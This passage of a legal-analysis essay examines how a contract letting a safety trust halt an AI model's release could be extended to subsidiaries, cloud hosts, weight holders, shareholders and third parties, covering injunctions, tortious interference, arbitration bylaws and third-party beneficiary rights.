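| Outsider | Does the halt contract bind it? | What would extend the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Operating subsidiary | Not automatically, but the parent is in breach if it lets the subsidiary release the model | A signed agreement to join the halt contract |
| Cloud host | No | A clause in the hosting contract that requires it to suspend a model named in a halt notice |
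| Distribution partner | No, and it may have its own right to receive the model | A distribution contract that suspends this right during a halt |
| Business customer | No, but it has no access while a hosted model is offline | Terms of service that allow suspension without compensation |
| Shareholder | No | A separate agreement that the shareholder signs; bylaws can do less |
| Employee | Not personally | Employment terms that require staff to obey halt notices |
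| Holder of released weights | No | Licence terms that the developer sets before publishing the weights |
| Rival developer | No | A halt contract of its own, or a law |

The subsidiary is the easiest party to add. It can sign a joinder, a short document in which a newcomer accepts an existing contract. The halt contract could bar the parent from giving any company a copy of a model's weights until that company signs a joinder. The joinder might read: "The subsidiary will obey halt notices as if it were the company, and will arbitrate any dispute about them under the halt contract."

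The trust should collect these signatures before any dispute. Kirtland, Connolly and colleagues (2023), in *International Arbitration*, explain that under several institutions' rules, including those of Singapore and the American Arbitration Association's international division, an outsider could join an existing arbitration only with written consent. A subsidiary under orders to release the model within days is unlikely to consent.

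Cloud hosts and distribution partners are harder cases because their contracts may conflict with the halt. If the developer has promised a partner access to each new model on its launch date, the halt does not cancel that promise. The developer would have to break one of the two contracts, and might prefer to break the one with the trust. A clause in the partner's contract that postpones delivery during a halt removes the conflict.

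The trust must also be able to enforce these clauses itself, because if the developer and the host are the only parties to the hosting contract, they can agree to ignore them. The trust could sign the hosting contract for this one purpose. The host would probably ask for protection in return, such as immunity from claims if it suspends a model because of a notice that later turns out to be wrong.

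When a halt order interrupts a hosted model, the main question for customers is who pays for the interruption. A hospital or bank that built its service on the model could sue the developer for loss of access, and its claim would not go to the trust's tribunal. The developer can reduce this risk with a clause in its terms of service, but large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which would need the same clause.

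Released weights are the most difficult case because anyone can copy them. Many developers publish weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users permanent, irrevocable rights. A developer could instead write a licence that ends when its safety committee issues a halt notice. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, which can justify an injunction. But whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, because a training process, not a human author, sets their values. The developer would also struggle to identify everyone who had downloaded the weights.

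Employees who sign a contract for a company are not normally bound by it personally. Perkins Coie describes an Arizona case in which a manager of rental cars sued over his pay. His employer relied on an arbitration clause in a vehicle agreement he had signed on behalf of his own company. The court held that the clause did not cover his personal employment claims. The chief executive who signs the halt contract for the developer would likewise not be personally liable under it for ignoring a notice.

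A rival developer has no connection with the contract. Competitors could each sign a halt contract, but agreeing among themselves to delay releases might breach antitrust law. A government can stop a rival without its consent, as the Commerce Department did when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5.

### What courts can do that arbitrators cannot

Section 7 of the Federal Arbitration Act gives arbitrators one useful power over outsiders. They can summon anyone to a hearing as a witness and require that person to bring documents. If the witness refuses, a court can compel attendance. The tribunal could use this power to obtain a cloud host's records of when a model went live, but it could not order the host to take the model down.

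A court can reach further once it has issued an injunction against the developer. Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction covers three groups of people, provided they have actual notice of it:

- the parties to the case
- the parties' officers, agents, employees and lawyers
- anyone else who is "in active concert or participation" with any of them

Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule. Neither rule requires a person who helps violate an order to have signed a contract or taken part in the case. The chief executive and the engineer who carried out the prohibited act would both personally risk contempt.

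In the Friday example, if a judge granted an injunction late on Saturday, the trust should send it on Sunday to the developer's senior staff, the cloud host and each distribution partner. A host that then supplied extra computers for Monday's launch would be helping the developer break the order.

A host that merely left an existing model running might not be bound by an order against the developer. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family obtained an injunction requiring the defendants to remove their defamatory posts. When the defendants did not respond, the family asked the court to enforce the injunction against a website hosting the posts. A federal appeals court refused because the website had done nothing to help the defendants since the injunction was issued. The trust should therefore ask the judge to make the developer instruct its host to shut the model down.

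The rule also does not cover people who act independently. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a court had forbidden a man to infringe a patent. His brother, who had worked for him, later set up his own business and infringed the same patent. The appeals court held that the brother was not in contempt, because a court cannot issue an injunction against the whole world. A company that downloaded a model's weights before the halt and now runs them for itself would be in the same position as the brother.

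England's Arbitration Act 2025 makes clear that the orders a court can grant to support an arbitration, such as orders to preserve evidence and temporary injunctions, also apply to people who are not parties to it. High Court judges had doubted that they could make such orders against non-parties. An English data centre might therefore have to keep a model's records, or delay the model's launch, while the arbitrators considered the case. But the court would still need jurisdiction over the data centre's owner and a good reason to restrain it, so the act would be of little help against a host in Texas.

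The trust could also sue an outsider for interfering with the halt contract. In most American states, it would have to prove that the outsider knew about the contract, intentionally caused the developer to break it, had no legal justification and caused a loss. In one such case, a Texas jury in 1985 ordered the oil company Texaco to pay $10.5 billion for persuading Getty Oil's owners to abandon a deal with Pennzoil. The companies later settled for $3 billion.

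A trust's loss would be too small for it to recover sums like these, so it would mainly want an injunction. It could prevent disputes over whether hosts and partners knew about the halt contract by sending each of them a copy when the developer signs it. A host or partner's best defence would be that it was only performing its own earlier contract with the developer. That defence would be weaker for a distribution partner that urged the chief executive to defy the committee than for a host that followed its customer's ordinary instructions.

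If the trust sues the cloud host, the host could try to invoke the arbitration clause the trust signed, much as GE Energy did. Kirtland and colleagues describe a 2021 decision that allows this under California law when the claims against the party that didn't sign are inseparable from claims the claimant must arbitrate. Arguing over this point alone could take the whole weekend. The halt contract should limit arbitration to disputes between companies that have signed it or a joinder, and leave claims against everyone else to the courts.

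### Shareholders and the limits of bylaws

Shareholders might challenge a halt in court, though the trust rarely needs to enforce one against them because they do not release models. A shareholder might sue the directors for signing the halt contract, or claim that the company misled the market about how easily its committee could delay a product. Bylaws apply to every shareholder without a signature, so a developer might hope to use them to move these lawsuits into private arbitration.

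Federal policy has become more favourable to mandatory arbitration clauses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had long treated them as an obstacle when companies applied to sell shares to the public. In September 2025 it announced that such a clause would no longer delay an application if the company disclosed it adequately. That December, Zion Oil & Gas became the first public company to adopt one in its bylaws, under Texas law, according to Cleary Gottlieb.

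Investors may resist. Glass Lewis, which advises large shareholders on how to vote, is among the firms that have warned they will recommend voting against such changes because of concerns about transparency. But public companies in Brazil have used arbitration clauses for more than twenty years under rules set by the country's stock exchange.

Delaware has moved in the opposite direction from the SEC. In 2025 the legislature extended section 115, which already covered claims about a company's internal affairs, to other claims that shareholders bring as shareholders about the company's business or their own rights. These would include many securities claims. A charter or bylaw can limit where shareholders bring these claims, but it must leave them at least one Delaware court with jurisdiction. An arbitral tribunal is not a court, so a bylaw that allowed only arbitration would be invalid.

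A company could argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides Delaware's restriction on arbitration bylaws, since states may not treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts. It would first have to persuade a court that a bylaw is an agreement to arbitrate, even though many shareholders will never have read it. Until a court decides the question, OpenAI's PBC and Anthropic, both Delaware companies, should expect to defend shareholder claims in court.

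Section 115 restricts charters and bylaws, but not a separate contract that a shareholder signs. A developer could therefore ask its largest investors to accept the halt contract, and to arbitrate disputes about it, as a condition of buying shares. Once listed, it could not get the same agreement from everyone who bought shares on the exchange. It could instead describe the halt contract in its listing documents, which would make it harder for later buyers to claim that a delay surprised them.

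### Outsiders who want the halt enforced

Some outsiders would want to help the trust. A third-party beneficiary is someone who did not sign a contract but can enforce it because the parties meant to benefit them. As Robinson Bradshaw's *Supreme Court Expands Stay And Appeal Rights Under The Federal Arbitration Act* explains, the contract's terms must make this intention clear. Merely standing to gain from the contract is not enough.

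California decides whether an outsider to a contract can sue under it using a three-part test from *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), which the California Court of Appeal cited in *Ford Motor Warranty Cases* (2023). The outsider must in fact benefit from the contract, and providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties. Letting the outsider sue must also fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. In *Goonewardene*, a worker sued her employer's payroll company and lost because the employer had hired the company mainly for its own convenience, not to benefit its staff.

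A member of the public who feared Monday's release could do better on the first two parts of the test, since a halt contract exists to protect the public. The third part would be the problem, because the developer would not have expected to give billions of people the right to sue it. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies broke a promise to the US government to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles, but California's highest court refused to let the residents sue. The contracts let the government recover money and settle disputes, and the court would not add thousands more claimants.

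Most commercial contracts avoid the question by expressly excluding third-party beneficiaries. The parties want to know who can sue them, and to be able to settle disputes or amend the contract without outsiders' consent. The parties to a halt contract have another reason for the exclusion, because a competitor could pose as a concerned member of the public and try to prolong a halt.

English law reaches a similar position by statute. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term benefits the outsider and the parties did not intend otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. If the contract requires disputes about that term to be arbitrated, the outsider normally has to arbitrate too.

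Excluding everyone makes sense for an ordinary sale, but in a halt contract it leaves the trust as the only enforcer. If the trustees were unavailable, short of money or afraid of the developer, nobody else could act. The parties can keep the general exclusion and make one exception, for example:

"Only the parties and the named evaluator may enforce this agreement. If the trust has not started proceedings within 12 hours of a breach, the evaluator may enforce the halt notice in the trust's place, in court or in arbitration. The parties may not change this clause without the evaluator's written consent."

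The last sentence is necessary because the parties to a contract can often withdraw an outsider's rights before the outsider has relied on them. The evaluator should also sign the clause, which would settle whether it had agreed to arbitrate. In the Friday example, the chief executive's refusal at 5 pm might not yet be a breach, since the company has until Monday to comply. The clause should therefore treat a clear refusal to obey as a breach. The evaluator could then go to a judge as early as 5 am on Saturday, 52 hours before the release.
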